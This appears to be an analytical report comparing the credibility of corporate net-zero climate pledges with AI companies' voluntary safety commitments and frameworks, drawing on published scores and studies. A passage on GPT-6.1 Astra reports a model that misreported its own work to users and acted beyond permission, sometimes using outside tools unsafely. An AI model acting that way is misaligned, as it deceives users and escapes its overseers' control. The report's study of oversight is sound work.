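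In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Nature Climate Change, January 2025), Lu, Kim and Jiang looked for the outcomes of targets that 1,041 companies had set for 2020.

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Target met | 633 | 60.8% |
| Target missed | 88 | 8.5% |
| No outcome found | 320 | 30.7% |

The failure rate was between 8.5%, if the 320 companies in the last row all met their targets, and 39%, if they all missed. The true rate is probably closer to 39%, since a company that has met its target has good reason to say so. Some of the 320 may have stayed silent for innocent reasons, such as a merger or a switch to a stricter target.

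The Finnish airline Finnair is one of the 320. When 2020 arrived, its financial statements did not mention the old target, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Finnair had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. Companies have no equivalent of the Paris Agreement's compliance committee, which follows up when a report is missing.

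There are also reasons to discount the 61% success rate somewhat. It is based on companies' own reports, and it doesn't measure how demanding their targets were. Richard Heede, a corporate emissions researcher quoted by Columbia News Service, calls such commitments "often modest". And 2020 was an unusually easy year to meet an emissions target, because the pandemic closed factories and grounded aircraft.

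### Who noticed

Lu and her colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Only 26 of those companies acknowledged in their reports that they had fallen short, and only 16 did so in plain words such as "missing" or "fail to achieve". None of the 88 issued a press release about missing its target. The press covered three of the failures, all of which the companies had already admitted in their own reports. The researchers found no coverage of the targets that disappeared.

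Companies that missed their emissions targets saw no significant change in their share prices, press sentiment, environmental ratings or the number of environmental shareholder proposals. Yet when companies announced these targets, their press coverage and environmental ratings had improved significantly, according to *Limited accountability and awareness corporate emissions target* (Lu, 2025).

Investors can also reward companies for announcing climate goals. UConn Today's *UConn Business Researchers Discover Voluntary Corporate Climate Goals Are Viewed Favorably* describes a study that found announcing a voluntary carbon goal raised a company's market value by about $490 million on average.

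In the four-country game, a penalty for broken pledges gave countries a reason to promise little. Companies, by contrast, have reason to promise a lot, because they gain from announcing a climate target and lose nothing measurable by missing it. Net-zero pledges fit this pattern fairly well, since they are far bolder than most 2020 targets and fall due long after today's executives have retired.

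### Do companies that pledge cut more?

A pledge might still change what a company does long before the deadline. This is hard to test because companies choose whether to pledge, and those already cutting their emissions may be more likely to do so (selection bias).

Suppose a cement maker has cut its emissions by 3% a year since 2018. In 2021 it pledges to reach net zero, and it keeps cutting at the same rate. A second company never pledges, and its emissions stay flat. Anyone who compares the two after 2021 will credit the pledge with a 3% annual cut, although it changed nothing. Comparing each company's emissions trend before and after 2021 avoids this error, because neither trend changed that year.

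That method fails if the first company pledged because it had just ordered a cleaner kiln, since its cuts would have sped up even without the pledge. Researchers therefore also try to match each company that pledged with one that looked similar beforehand but did not pledge.

Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate net zero targets*, used both methods on large companies, mostly in high-emitting sectors. In their sample of 1,972 companies, the number with a long-term net-zero target rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024. Companies that adopted a target were already doing considerably more on climate. Before adoption they averaged 1.84 on a score that gives more weight to rarer and harder climate practices, against 1.21 for the comparison group. After matching on this score, market value, emissions, region and sector, the averages were 1.75 for adopters and 1.73 for the comparison group.

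Compared with these matched companies, the companies with targets seemed to reduce emissions slightly over the next few years, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out that the targets had no effect. A large or immediate cut looks unlikely, but a modest one could still emerge. The emissions data end in 2023, and a steelmaker that decided on a new furnace in 2021 might not have finished building it by then.

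Management practices changed more clearly. Companies with targets made more progress on demanding practices, such as planning for different climate scenarios and charging their own divisions for carbon. But the improvement began in the year before the announcement, mainly among companies that pledged in 2021. These companies seem to have pledged publicly after they had already begun to change. Companies without targets caught up on basic practices, such as publishing a climate policy.

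Other studies disagree about which companies pledge. Bolton and Kacperczyk (2025), in *Firm Commitments*, found that companies reduced their emissions after making commitments, but tended to be lower emitters already, so the effect on total corporate emissions was small. Bauer, Offner and colleagues, in *Green Pledges*, found that companies announcing green pledges were larger and dirtier than others, and that pledges predicted sizable falls in emissions, especially in dirty industries. The second result is the best statistical evidence in favour of pledges. If it holds, some of the companies whose emissions matter most are making them. But a pledge can predict a fall in emissions without causing it, as the cement maker with the new kiln shows.

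AI pledges raise the same problem. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a safety framework in 2023, before companies pledged to do so in the Seoul commitments, so those frameworks are weak evidence of what the commitments achieved.

### Banks with net-zero commitments

The clearest negative result concerns banks. More than 138 banks, with over 40% of the world's banking assets, had joined the Net-Zero Banking Alliance by the time Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, examined what membership changed. Members promised to align their lending with net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets for specific sectors within 18 months of joining. (Many large banks have since left.)

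A bank can keep such a promise in two ways. It can divest, lending less to polluters and more to cleaner companies, or it can engage, continuing to lend to polluters but pressing them to change. The researchers tested for both, using the European Central Bank's register of nearly all lending to companies in the euro area. Because most of these banks' lending to mining, oil and gas goes to companies outside the euro area, the researchers also used data on the banks' worldwide lending by sector.

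They found that banks in the alliance did not reduce lending to the sectors they had named as priorities any more than other banks did. The estimates rule out a difference larger than 2.6%, or 4% for mining, which here includes oil and gas. Alliance members also did not charge polluters higher interest or finance more renewable power projects than other banks.

The banks' engagement with borrowers was no more effective. Companies that borrowed from alliance members were no more likely to set a climate target after their bank joined, and they did not significantly reduce their emissions. The emissions figures came from the EU's carbon market, which requires verified data, so they don't depend on what borrowers chose to disclose.

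This evidence is stronger than the null result for companies in general, because the estimates are precise enough to rule out even moderate effects on lending. It covers only the first few years after the alliance began in 2021, and long-term loans take time to be repaid. But banks can change the terms of new loans much faster than a company can rebuild a steelworks, and even so, interest rates didn't change. The banks' ratings for environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance did improve.

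Later evidence shows little sign of a delayed effect. TPI Centre's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025) reports that 61% of the banks it assessed had no policy to encourage high-emitting clients to change. None had committed to end all activities dedicated to new oil and gas fields and new coal capacity.

### How greenwashing works

Greenwashing means claiming a better environmental record or plan than the facts support. It doesn't require false figures. For example, a carmaker could announce that it will halve its emissions by 2030 while changing very little.

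1. The carmaker is responsible for 100 million tonnes of emissions a year. Scopes 1 and 2, its factories and energy, account for 2 million. The pledge leaves out the other 98 million, which are scope 3.
2. It measures the cut from an earlier year in which its factories were unusually busy and scopes 1 and 2 came to 2.5 million tonnes. Half of that is 1.25 million.
3. It plans to buy offsets, which are credits for emissions that somebody else avoids or removes, for 0.5 million tonnes. It can therefore emit 1.75 million tonnes and still report 1.25 million.

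The carmaker has to cut the emissions covered by its pledge by only 0.25 million tonnes, from the present 2 million to 1.75 million. That is 12.5% of the covered emissions and 0.25% of its total emissions. If the offsets pay to protect a forest that nobody was going to cut down, they do not reduce emissions any further.

Real companies have made each of these choices. About a third of the companies in one study did not disclose scope 3 emissions that were material to their business, according to Insurance Journal's *Most Corporate Climate Transition Plans Aren’t Credible, Study Finds* (2025). In *Net Zero Stocktake 2025*, Straub, Smit and colleagues (2025) found that more than a quarter of companies planned to use carbon removals but only 4% had set a separate target for them. Without a separate target, nobody can tell how much of a company's "net" cut will come from reducing its emissions.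 Almost a third of the companies planning to buy removals relied entirely on nature, mostly forests and land, which can release the carbon again if burned or cleared.

A company can also report emissions per unit of revenue instead of total emissions. Between 2019 and 2023, emissions per unit of revenue fell by about 25% on average in Dietz and Hastreiter's sample, while total emissions fell by only about 7%. Higher prices alone will reduce emissions per unit of revenue, because they raise revenue without changing total emissions.

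#### What a later date costs

The bank HSBC used to aim for net zero by 2030 across its operations, travel and supply chain. It now aims for a 40% cut by 2030 and net zero by 2050 (Tatlow, 2026, *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target*). HSBC still has a net-zero target, so a simple count of pledges would show no change.

For illustration, this comparison starts with the bank's net emissions at 100 units a year in 2020 and has them fall in a straight line to each target. These are not HSBC's own figures.

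| Period | Units emitted under the old target | Units emitted under the new target |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2030 | 500 | 800 |
| 2030–2050 | 0 | 600 |
| Total | 500 | 1,400 |

The new pledge allows 2.8 times as many emissions as the old one. Warming depends on the total carbon dioxide that accumulates in the air, so two companies that both reach net zero can cause very different amounts of warming before they get there. The emissions of the companies a bank lends to are usually far larger than the bank's own, and neither version of the target covers them.

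HSBC disclosed the change on a web page, in what Tatlow calls neutral language. UBS moved a target from 2025 to 2035 and reported this on page 44 of its sustainability report. Wells Fargo dropped its scope 3 targets and explained the decision in a drop-down section of its website. All three banks disclosed their changes, but a reader would have needed the old version to see how much they had removed.

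Shell and Volvo softened their 2030 targets by replacing a single number with a range. Shell's target for cutting its carbon intensity went from 20% to 15–20%, and Volvo's for cutting emissions went from 75% to 65–75%. Each company can now meet its target by reaching the low end of the range.

### How good are the pledges now?

Corporate pledges have so far survived the political backlash against net zero, at least in name. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) counts 1,246 large listed companies with net-zero or similar targets, or 64% of those it follows. That number is almost the same as a year earlier. Of the companies with targets, 78% now have a plan for meeting them, up from 69%. Only 11% meet all seven of the tracker's minimum criteria for a sound pledge, up from 7%.

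The tracker also found that more of the world's 50 largest listed companies had weakened or dropped targets than had strengthened them, mostly since 2024 and particularly in finance and in oil and gas. So the number of pledges has held steady, but some of the most important ones have become easier to keep.

Company disclosures are more encouraging. Straub and colleagues cite a 2025 review by the accounting firm PwC, in which nearly 85% of companies had kept or strengthened their targets and two-thirds were on track. But PwC used data from CDP, a platform to which companies report voluntarily, so companies with poor figures could choose not to report.

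The Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor, which the research group NewClimate Institute produces with the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, closely studies a small group of multinationals. The 51 companies in its 2024 analysis planned a median emissions cut of about 30% by 2030, according to Trellis' *Steeper corporate emissions cuts needed 2030 keep Paris Agreement alive*, well short of the 43% that the Monitor describes as necessary for the 1.5°C goal.

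NewClimate Institute's *Behind the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor* (2026) reports that the Monitor has assessed 55 companies over four editions and given none an overall rating of high integrity. None of the 20 technology, fashion, food and car companies in the 2025 edition reached even the middle grade, according to Carbon Market Watch's *No corporation gets top marks for its climate strategy* (2025). The Monitor applies demanding standards to a small sample, so its results don't describe companies in general, but they do show that size and money haven't been enough to produce a convincing plan.

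### What pledges are good for

The Monitor nevertheless identified individual targets worth copying. Apple has committed to 100% renewable electricity throughout its value chain by 2030, and the clothing company H&M has set the same goal for its suppliers. Danone has a target for methane from fresh milk production. Unlike "net zero by 2050", each of these targets names something that particular managers can buy, build or require from a supplier within a few years.

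The best defence of corporate pledges is that they help companies coordinate long-term planning. A company planning a factory that will run for 30 years has to guess what 2050 will look like, and a target lets its engineers, finance department and suppliers work from the same guess. Dietz and Hastreiter found progress in scenario planning and internal carbon prices, which is what the early stages of such coordination would look like. They also point out that a company may reasonably wait for cheaper technology or clearer government policy before spending heavily, so slow progress is not proof of bad faith.

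Although missing their 2020 targets would apparently have had very few consequences for them, 633 companies reported meeting them. Some of the targets were easy, but at least some of the companies probably worked to meet theirs.

### What courts and regulators have found misleading

Shareholders and the press have mostly ignored missed targets, but courts and regulators have begun to act on companies' claims about their climate efforts. Some of the best-known cases involve three European companies.

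- **KLM.** In March 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that 15 of the 19 advertising statements it examined were misleading. Some made vague claims of environmental benefit. Others painted too rosy a picture of how far measures such as alternative fuels and tree planting reduce the harm from flying. KLM no longer used the statements, and the court did not order it to publish a correction.
- **DWS.** The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined this German asset manager $19 million in 2023 for misstatements about how it used ESG factors in its investments. In 2025 Frankfurt prosecutors fined it a further €25 million over claims that it was a leader in ESG and that ESG was part of its "DNA", which did not match how it worked in practice.
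- **TotalEnergies.** In October 2025 a Paris court held that the oil company had misled consumers by advertising its ambition to be carbon neutral by 2050 and its role in the energy transition while it was expanding oil and gas production. The court ordered it to remove the statements.

The TotalEnergies ruling matters most for net-zero pledges because it concerns a distant goal that the company could still, in theory, reach. The court could compare the advertising with what the company was doing at the time, without waiting until 2050.

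None of the three cases penalised a company for missing an emissions target. They concerned mismatches between what a company said and what it did, which a company can fix by changing either one. Finnair's old target, which stopped appearing in its financial statements, would have given a court much weaker grounds for ruling against the company than an advertisement would.

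## How well have AI companies kept their commitments?

Most companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published a frontier safety framework. But most of these frameworks are vague, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a company follows its own. Several groups have scored AI companies on their promises, and the results look contradictory because the groups measured different things. OpenAI, for instance, scored 83% in one study and 33% in another.

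It helps to assess separately whether a company published a framework, whether the framework is any good, and whether the company followed it. Suppose company A publishes a framework that promises only to "consider" safeguards, and then considers them, while company B publishes a strict framework and ignores it. Counting published frameworks would give both companies credit, and grading the text would rank company B higher, although only company A did what it promised.

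### Who published a framework

Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by December 2025, the original 16 and four that joined later. Twelve of them, or 60%, had published a framework, according to that month's version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. By comparison, 86% of countries eventually filed their third NDC. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

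The February 2025 deadline seems to have changed what companies did. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, wrote from the Paris summit that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 had published frameworks and that Google DeepMind had updated its own. The timing of these documents is decent evidence of the deadline's effect, though Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks predate the pledge and so can't be credited to it.

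Just after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original 16 signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B−. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, divides the tracker's count into six companies that had fully met the commitments, four that had partly met them and six that had fallen short.

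METR's list also has six original signatories without a full framework, so these are probably the six that fell short. But the tracker's ten failures include Meta and xAI, which had both published something. Ten of the 16 companies pass if publishing a framework is enough, but only six pass if the framework must also contain everything the company promised.

Some of the missing frameworks are very late. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, still lists Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) as signatories without a published framework. Mistral was almost 16 months past the deadline by then, but it signed the Paris Call that November.

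### How strong the frameworks are

The most important Seoul promise was to hold back a model that is too dangerous. According to METR's comparison of the 12 frameworks, nine have thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. Only six have all three parts of the promise: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

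Six of the 20 signatories had put the whole promise into a framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, four of those six (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

METR records whether a clause exists but doesn't grade it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the same 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100%. Firm promises earned more than discretionary ones, so "we will pause" would score higher than "we may consider pausing".

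Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice among the 12 companies on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
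| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Almost no company had a process for discovering kinds of risk it hadn't already listed. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. For the risk of losing control of a model, companies mostly described open research questions instead of safeguards. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

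The totals are low partly because the standard is demanding. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices, and Stelling and colleagues describe their own criteria as aspirational. The last column is harder to excuse because it includes only practices that some AI company has already put in writing. A company could triple the median score by adopting those practices. The researchers disclose that SaferAI, the nonprofit where they worked, also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. This is a reason to treat G42's rank with some caution.

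Even this detailed study can't establish whether a framework would work. It checks whether a company describes a process, so a company could still score well with a clear threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model.

### What companies can show they did

The 2023 White House commitments are a better place to look for evidence of conduct because they consist mostly of activities. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies that had signed by 2024. For example, they split the promise to protect model weights into three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

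A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers scored every case separately, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average score was about 53%, or 54% in the abstract of the conference version. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%.

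A company may have scored low because it disclosed little, even if it did what it promised. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could have guarded its weights perfectly and still scored zero if it published nothing about how. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on weight security, and the average was 17%. (The results section gives 22.9%, which is impossible because eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds.) Some secrecy about defences is justified, but Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each published enough to meet two of the three indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

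The method can also be too generous. Half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images, yet they got full marks for labelling such content. Those marks were worth four of the 30 points, or 13%, the same as Apple's total score. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum simply because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government itself.

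The scores also can't tell us how much of the 53% the companies would have done without the pledge, because there are no scores from before July 2023. The seven companies that signed that month averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The same selection problem makes net-zero pledges hard to assess.

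A year after the first signing, *MIT Technology Review* asked the original seven companies directly about their progress, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the replies showed a fair amount of red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of progress on sharing information, outside reporting of flaws and public reporting. The two methods have different weaknesses, so it is somewhat reassuring that they produced broadly the same pattern.

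### One grade for everything

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, takes the broadest approach. For the July 2026 edition of its index, it used public sources and a survey, which five of the companies answered, to collect evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

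These grades measure safety in general, and only a small part of them depends on whether companies kept their promises. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so they can't have broken them. The indicators also cover military work and whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which none of the pledges in this comparison required.

The table sets the index beside the two academic studies for some of the best-known companies.

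| Company | White House commitments, from public documents (Wang and colleagues) | Strength of framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall safety (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
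| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral AI | Did not sign | No framework | F |

The rankings are fairly similar, with OpenAI and Anthropic ahead in every column, but the scores differ enough between columns that a company could cite whichever suited it. OpenAI could truthfully say that it had met 25 of 30 indicators for its White House commitments, and a critic could truthfully say that its framework earned a third of the available marks.

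The index tracks whether companies follow their Seoul frameworks, listing those of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. But Anthropic's entry relies on the company's own survey answer, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify individual companies' claims. These entries are closer to a country's own progress report than to an expert review of that report.

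### Missing documents and delayed models

The easiest lapses to prove are missing documents. In July 2025 xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card), although it had promised in its framework to share test results. Stelling and colleagues cite this as an example of a company not following through. They also note that Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and that the final version, released in August, omitted those thresholds. Because a draft is not quite a commitment, this doesn't prove that xAI broke a promise about dangerous models, but it does show how hard it is to hold a company to a limit it can still remove.

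Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI faced a similar complaint in September 2026. The Midas Project accused it of releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one for loss of control. The group argued that this may also have broken California law, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If the group is right, OpenAI failed to publish the assessments but may still have carried them out.

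Evidence in OpenAI's favour came two weeks later, when the company cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report, it did so because the model had become worse in two respects. The model was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

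OpenAI's safety tests evidently can affect its decisions, since cancelling a model weeks before its release is expensive. The cancellation is weaker evidence that the company keeps its Seoul promise, because neither fault, as described, clearly crosses a threshold for severe risk. A company might also hold back an assistant that misreports its own work simply because it is a bad product.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos comes closer to what the Seoul text describes. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and Anthropic judged it too dangerous to release without tight restrictions. In June 2026 the company publicly released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it, citing national security. Anthropic seems to have tested, restricted and then added safeguards, as it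 had promised, but the government did not accept its judgement that Fable 5 was safe enough.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but a company that hasn't published one may still have one. Mistral, for example, has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework, so regulators may have a document that the public hasn't seen.

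Outsiders can also judge much of a framework's quality by reading it, including whether it has thresholds, who decides, and how often it uses "may". But they can't tell whether the company's tests would detect a dangerous model, because that depends on details that companies keep private.

Outsiders mostly cannot see whether a company follows its framework. They can when the company has promised to publish something, as with Grok 4, or chooses to announce a decision, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. If a company quietly ignored a worrying test result, the public would not find out unless an employee spoke up. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with good practices and sparse documentation can look worse than one with poor practices and impressive documentation, and that only independent auditing can tell them apart.

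The auditors that the White House accord requires could do this. But unless the companies publish the auditors' conclusions, next year's trackers will still have to rely on public documents and the companies' own answers.

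## What makes a voluntary pledge credible, and do AI pledges qualify?

A pledge is credible if it commits a company to something outsiders can check, soon enough that today's managers will have to answer for the result. Climate governance has detailed criteria based on this idea, developed largely in response to net-zero pledges that fell short of it. By those criteria, the Seoul commitments, the White House accord and the Paris Call each have strengths, but all three are weak on independent checking.

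### What the UN asks of a net-zero pledge

In March 2022 the UN Secretary-General set up an expert group to write clearer standards for net-zero pledges by businesses, investors, cities and regions, according to the United Nations' *Integrity Matters* page. Higham (2022) attributes the decision to growing concern about greenwashing. The group presented its report at COP27 that November. The report's ten recommendations appear below, each with its nearest equivalent for an AI pledge.

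| Recommendation | What the group asks for | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pledge | A public promise by the organisation's leaders to reach net zero by 2050 or sooner, with interim targets | A public text that the chief executive signs |
| 2. Targets | Short-, medium- and long-term cuts covering scopes 1, 2 and 3 | Dated steps covering a model from training to release |
| 3. Offsets | No counting of carbon credits towards interim targets | None |
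| 4. Plan | A published plan for meeting the targets, with regular updates | A frontier safety framework |
| 5. Fossil fuels | An end to expanding fossil fuel supply, and a move to renewables | A condition under which the company stops |
| 6. Lobbying | Lobbying that supports the pledge, including through trade associations | The same |
| 7. People and nature | An end to deforestation in operations and supply chains | None |
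| 8. Transparency | Yearly public reports in a comparable format, with independent verification | The same |
| 9. Just transition | Investment in developing countries' move to clean energy | None |
| 10. Regulation | Binding rules from governments, starting with large emitters | The same |

The carmaker that halved its emissions on paper would fail the second and third recommendations. If its pledge covered all 100 million tonnes and excluded offsets, it would have to cut about 50 million tonnes instead of 0.25 million. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2022) said the recommendations together create a universal definition of net zero. But the expert group couldn't make anyone adopt it, and a company that ignores it can still advertise a net-zero target.

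### How the Science Based Targets initiative checks companies

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) is the best-known judge of corporate climate targets. The UN Global Compact, the disclosure platform CDP, and two environmental organisations, WWF and the World Resources Institute (WRI), founded it in 2015.

A company commits to setting a target, then has two years to submit one. It measures its emissions, chooses a target five to ten years ahead and pays SBTi a fee to check the target against published criteria. For scopes 1 and 2, the usual minimum is a yearly cut equal to 4.2% of base-year emissions, so a company that emitted 100 tonnes in 2020 would have to reach 58 tonnes by 2030. If scope 3 makes up at least 40% of a company's total emissions, it also needs a target covering at least two-thirds of its scope 3 emissions. It can't count offsets towards any of these targets. To have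 a net-zero target approved, most companies must also plan to cut emissions by at least 90% by 2050 and balance the rest with removals.

These rules come from the first version of SBTi's net-zero standard, launched in 2021. Under them, SBTi approves a company's target but doesn't check whether the company meets it. In 2025, SBTi consulted on drafts of a second version, which it planned to require for new targets from 2028. The drafts add an assessment of progress at the end of each target period, which is probably their most useful change given the missing results of 2020.

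SBTi has enforced its deadlines. In March 2024 it removed the net-zero commitments of more than 200 companies, including Microsoft and Unilever, which had not submitted targets in time. But a month later it damaged its credibility when its trustees announced that companies would be able to use carbon credits against scope 3 emissions. Staff protested that the trustees had bypassed the normal process and called for the chief executive to resign. SBTi then said that its existing rules still applied, and the chief executive left that summer, citing personal reasons. Critics also questioned its dependence on large donors such as the Bezos Earth Fund, which supports carbon markets.

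SBTi's fees create another conflict of interest, because a validator that rejects too many targets may lose customers. SBTi has since moved validation into a subsidiary, separating the people who write the rules from those who approve targets, but companies still pay for validation.

In October 2026 a coalition of civil society groups addressed these problems in *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter with 44 signatories, including Oxfam and Transparency International. The signatories want standards bodies to disclose their funding, keep public registers of interests and limit the other services auditors can sell to the companies they assess. They also want scientific evidence to take priority over majority opinion in consultations. WRI, one of SBTi's founders, welcomed the principles, as Wright (2026) reports in *WRI welcomes new principles for good governance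 in corporate standards*.

### Grading countries' promises

Rogelj and colleagues (2023), in *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk*, applied a shorter test to countries' net-zero targets. They asked whether each target was legally binding, whether the government had published a credible plan for meeting it, and whether existing policies already put emissions on a downward path. They had low or very low confidence in about 90% of the 35 targets they graded.

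The grades make a large difference to the forecast. The central estimate was about 1.7°C of warming if countries met every target and 2.6°C if they carried out only the policies already in place. Taking all net-zero promises at face value therefore gives a much lower estimate of warming than the evidence supports.

The third question is the hardest to answer with words alone. A government can pass a law and publish a plan in the same week, but its emissions won't start falling until its policies change what people build and burn.

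### A short test for AI pledges

Some of the UN criteria apply easily to AI. A company can align its lobbying with a safety pledge and report on it annually, just as it can with a climate pledge.

Near-term targets don't transfer well from climate pledges to AI pledges, because AI risk has no common unit. A carmaker can promise to halve its emissions by 2030 and count the tonnes, but an AI company that promised to halve its models' risk by 2028 would have nothing to count. The best available substitute is a promise to do something specific by a set date, such as publishing a framework by February. This is easier to check than a promise about risk, but a company can meet the deadline without making any model safer.

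Carbon offsets also have no equivalent in AI. A carbon credit balances a tonne of emissions against a tonne cut or removed elsewhere, but nobody can calculate how much safety research would make up for releasing a dangerous model. A credibility test for AI pledges can therefore leave offsets out, unless a company claims that its research makes up for such a release.

Seven questions remain. The verdicts on the accord rest on Mascellino's account of its terms and on the dates that Stan lists.

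| Question | Seoul commitments | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a checkable step due by a set date? | Partly: frameworks were due in February 2025, and nothing since | Yes: auditors by 31 December 2026, internal standards a month later | No: it has no dates |
| Does the pledge cover training and internal use? | Partly: tests during training only "as appropriate" | Partly: it covers training and deployment, without singling out internal use | Yes: developers must be able to shut models down during both |
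| Does it state when a company must stop? | Yes: when safeguards can't keep risk below the company's threshold | No: the board committee must see that problems are fixed, but no finding requires a halt | No: developers need a way to shut a model down, but no event obliges them to use it |
| Must each company publish a plan? | Yes: its frontier safety framework | Partly: a roadmap for technical controls, but no risk limits | No: it promises a shared framework instead |
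| Must lobbying match the pledge? | No: not mentioned | No: not mentioned | No: not mentioned |
| Must companies report publicly on a schedule? | Partly: they promise openness, with no schedule | No: reports go to the board | Partly: they promise to publish evaluation findings, with no schedule |
| Must someone independent check? | No: companies explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" | Partly: an outside auditor, with no definition of independence | Partly: firm only where national authorities have set or recognised standards |

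Only four of the 21 verdicts are a clear yes. A company that signed all three texts, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, does better. Its best verdicts in each row are four yeses, two partlys and one no. The no is for lobbying, and it doesn't measure AI companies' actual lobbying record. But this count overstates how well the texts combine, because the accord's deadlines apply to hiring auditors and writing internal standards. They don't require companies to renew the thresholds they published under the Seoul commitments.

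The Paris Call partly meets the criterion of independent checking because, in the text Government.nl published, its promise to comply with national safety standards includes independent third-party evaluation under the authorities' oversight. Where no such standards exist, only its weaker clause on outside evaluation applies.

These criteria were foreseeable in 2023. Days after that year's White House commitments, *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* (Morar and Trivedi, 2023) called for target dates, interim reports, independent auditing and consequences for companies that fell short. It also called for civil society groups to help define the standards, and warned that the process could otherwise become a narrow compliance exercise. Three years later, the accord has dates and auditors but no agreed consequences, and neither Mascellino nor Stan describes any role for civil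 society in it.

The grades in the table are based on written promises, so they don't measure companies' existing conduct, which Rogelj and colleagues assessed for countries. The compliance scores cover part of that conduct. Assessing the rest requires inspections inside the companies, so the row on the accord's auditors is the most important in the table.

### How independent will the auditors be?

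Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then assess them. It could also agree to leave a major risk out of its review, and customers might still read a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

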